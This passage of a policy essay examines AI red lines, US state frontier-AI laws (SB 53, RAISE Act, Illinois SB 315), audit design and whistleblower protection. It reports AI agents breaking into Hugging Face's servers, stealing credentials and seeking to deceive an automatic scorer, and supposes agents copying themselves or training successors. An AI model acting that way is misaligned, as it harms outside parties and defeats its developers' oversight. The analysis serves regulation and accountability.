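The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI's agents acted on their own, since no person told them to break in. But IDAIS gave no figure for "serious financial losses" and didn't define "equivalent harm", so a regulator would have to decide whether stolen credentials and an intrusion into another company's servers are serious enough. The line also forbids being *able* to carry out such attacks. Agents that broke into one company could perhaps have done expensive damage to another, so a strict regulator could say OpenAI had crossed the line even if Hugging Face lost nothing.

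Violations of a narrower rule would be easier to judge. For example, governments could forbid developers to let an AI system enter any outside computer without its owner's permission. OpenAI would clearly have broken that rule in July. But the rule would also cover an agent that guessed the password to a stranger's weather station, and people may not want the same consequence in both cases.

A model that copies itself to a rented server without anyone's knowledge clearly crosses the self-improvement line too. The case is less clear if a manager tells a group of agents to build a better successor and approves the project once, and the agents then design the training, run it and choose the best result over the next month. IDAIS's wording forbids this, because a human approved the work but didn't assist with it. The Global Call's example covers only systems that can copy or significantly improve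 themselves "without explicit human authorization", so the company could say that the manager's approval was enough.

Companies have a strong reason to prefer the looser wording, because handing over research to AI would save them time and money. Whichever wording governments chose, the evidence would be in the developer's own records of who approved what, so nobody could enforce the line without access to those records.

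The Global Call's organisers suggest an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. They also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That record is encouraging, but a model's abilities can't be weighed like a stockpile. Inspectors would have to measure them with tasks that the model might recognise as tests.

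In 2024 IDAIS wanted tests for its red lines to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them. There may be little time to prepare those tests. At the group's 2026 meeting in London, scientists warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

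### What the law now fixes

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) write part of this into law and share most of their definitions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

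Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of these:

- Someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

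| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
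| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The duties cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a model below that threshold isn't covered, however dangerous it is. Most of the duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change these definitions.

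These laws might not require OpenAI to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Accounts of the breach don't describe any deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. The agents looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer in a test that wasn't designed to provoke this. But a scorer may not count as "controls or monitoring", and OpenAI could argue that the agents' behaviour didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So an escape that contributed to Coxon's resignation might not count as a critical safety incident. The legislatures could fix this by adding unauthorised access to outside computers to the list of such incidents.

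The laws do more to make companies' own statements checkable. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. It also can't make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about whether it has followed its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. So a company that promises a test and skips it can now face a fine as well as bad publicity. But it can avoid the fine by changing the promise first, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. That rule would have allowed Anthropic's changes of May 2026, two weeks before it judged Mythos 5.

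SB 53's fines are small. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the late changes. The European Commission has had much stronger powers since August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million.

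### Whom can an employee tell?

California protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it.

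Outside evaluators aren't on that list. If Korbak and Balesni had sent evidence of a danger to METR or Redwood, SB 53's main protection wouldn't have covered the disclosure, but it would have if they had sent the same evidence to the attorney general. The list therefore partly addresses Achiam's worry that employees would decide for themselves what to disclose, because it limits that protection to disclosures made to recipients with a duty to act.

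SB 53 is most useful for judging an alleged retaliation. An employee has to show that protected activity probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. OpenAI hasn't said whether this was true of its three researchers, and in a lawsuit that met these conditions it would have to produce evidence. Illinois law protects the same group of employees but doesn't include this rule on proof.

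### Who pays, chooses and dismisses the checker?

From 2028, every large developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent auditor each year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. Their laws only make developers describe how they use outside assessors. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

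The Illinois auditor must have access to whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in redacted form. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

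But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and nothing in the Act stops it from choosing a more lenient one the next year. An auditor that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed. The audit covers whether the developer complied with its legal duties, including following its own framework, but doesn't have to cover whether the framework's limits are sensible. An auditor could correctly give a clean report to a company with a weak framework.

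The federal arrangement leaves more to the companies. Under the accord they signed with President Trump in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also set a January date for board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor passage in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

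So the auditors will start work up to a month before there is a standard to audit against. That could help if they have a say in writing it. Otherwise, the companies will have chosen both the auditors and the standard.

Outside access can be valuable even when a company grants it voluntarily. In October 2026, METR, which OpenAI had given inside access, reported gaps in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI reported changes. But a company that grants access voluntarily can refuse it when it has more to hide.

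New York has a better way of paying, because large developers must cover the costs of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services but can't choose or dismiss its staff. The office reviews incident reports but doesn't audit models. The department does have broad authority to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A state could combine the two approaches by charging developers a levy and assigning each one an auditor that only the state could replace.

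### Rewriting three claims so that someone can check them

An auditor also needs a claim that is specific enough to test. The table adds the missing limits, judges and consequences to three statements from earlier disputes. These additions are invented, except for the 5% a year figure, which is OpenAI's 20% pledge divided evenly over its four years.

| | OpenAI's computing pledge | OpenAI's "more guardrails" | Leike's complaint about safety culture |
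| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | The computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | OpenAI's models in the Pentagon's classified cloud | OpenAI's process for launching models |
| Hazard | AI that people can't control | Tracking Americans with purchased data | Launching a model that nobody has properly checked |
| Measure | Use by research projects on a list fixed at the start | Staged tracking requests that get past the classifiers | Launches that went ahead with a required safety check unfinished |
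| Limit | At least 5% of the total each year | None out of 3,000 | None |
| Date | Every July from 2024 to 2027 | Every six months | The year to May 2024 |
| Judge | An accounting firm that OpenAI can't replace before 2027 | Inspectors with security clearances who report to Congress | An outside auditor with access to launch records |
| Consequence | No new large training run until OpenAI makes up the shortfall | OpenAI suspends the service until it fixes the classifiers | The board has to approve every launch for a year |

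The computing pledge becomes fully checkable. If OpenAI's records showed that the listed projects had used only 2% of the total in the first year, the accountants would report the shortfall in July 2024. Under the original wording, OpenAI could have answered that it still had three years left. Dissolving the team wouldn't have ended the obligation, because the new version applies to a list of projects.

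A yearly minimum would reduce OpenAI's flexibility. Researchers might sensibly use little computing power while they work out what to try, and the minimum would push them to run experiments before they were ready. The pledge also covers only how much computing power the company uses, so OpenAI could meet every target and still not know how to control a superintelligent system.

The guardrails claim becomes only partly checkable. If all 3,000 staged requests failed to get through, the 3/*n* rule would support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar requests succeed. But an analyst may word a real request differently from the testers, and the public would have to trust inspectors whose evidence is classified. Autonomous weapons would need a separate test. The point of the original claim was a comparison with Anthropic, but the two companies' protections have no common measure because Anthropic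 relied on a contractual ban and had no classifiers to test.

Leike's complaint is the hardest to check because it was about culture as well as processes, and launch records show only whether staff completed the process. Even if OpenAI had finished every required check, Leike could still be right that the checks were too easy or that people were afraid to object. An anonymous survey could ask staff whether they would raise a problem that might delay a launch, but honest answers would depend on trust, which Leike thought was missing.

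Warnings that aren't in this form still deserve attention. Leike had left the company, so he couldn't look up its launch records, but his vague complaint gave journalists and regulators a reason to investigate. It is fair to hold companies to a higher standard, because they have the records and choose the wording of their promises.

### Objections to relying on checks

People will adjust their work to suit whatever is measured. Once accountants count the computing power that certain projects use, managers have a reason to move ordinary product work into those projects. Fixing the list of projects in advance and letting the accountants inspect jobs at random would make this harder. For tests of models, the checker can keep the questions secret and change them regularly. None of this removes the incentive to cheat, but a company that cheats has to mislead someone about a definite fact, and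 that deception is easier to prove than a lack of commitment to safety.

Secrecy is a harder problem because some of it is justified. All three states let developers black out information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public will get only yearly summaries that don't name the companies, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the government's confidential, voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models.

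A regulator can keep a dangerous detail secret and still publish the test, the limit and whether the company passed. Learning that a model failed 4 out of 300 trials doesn't help anyone make a pathogen. Keeping the framework secret is much harder to defend, because outsiders then can't tell what a pass means.

Checks can also draw attention away from what they leave out. Suppose a chatbot gives fatal medical advice to 60 people in 60 separate conversations. This would probably fall outside the three states' definition of catastrophic risk, because the deaths don't come from a single incident and bad medical advice isn't among the listed kinds of conduct. Discrimination isn't covered either. Legislators can add hazards, each with its own measure, and other laws may already apply to some of them. But nobody can write a test for an unforeseen danger, so auditors need some time and access to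 look for problems that aren't on their list.

No test can settle who has the right to decide which requests get blocked. Suppose the inspectors found that OpenAI's classifiers had blocked every staged request to track Americans. OpenAI could present this as proof that its guardrails work. The Pentagon could accept the result and still object that some of the requests were lawful and that a supplier has no business blocking them.

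California's law does not address this dispute. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Congress could settle the dispute by deciding whether the military may track Americans with purchased data, and whether a company that supplies the military may refuse to help.
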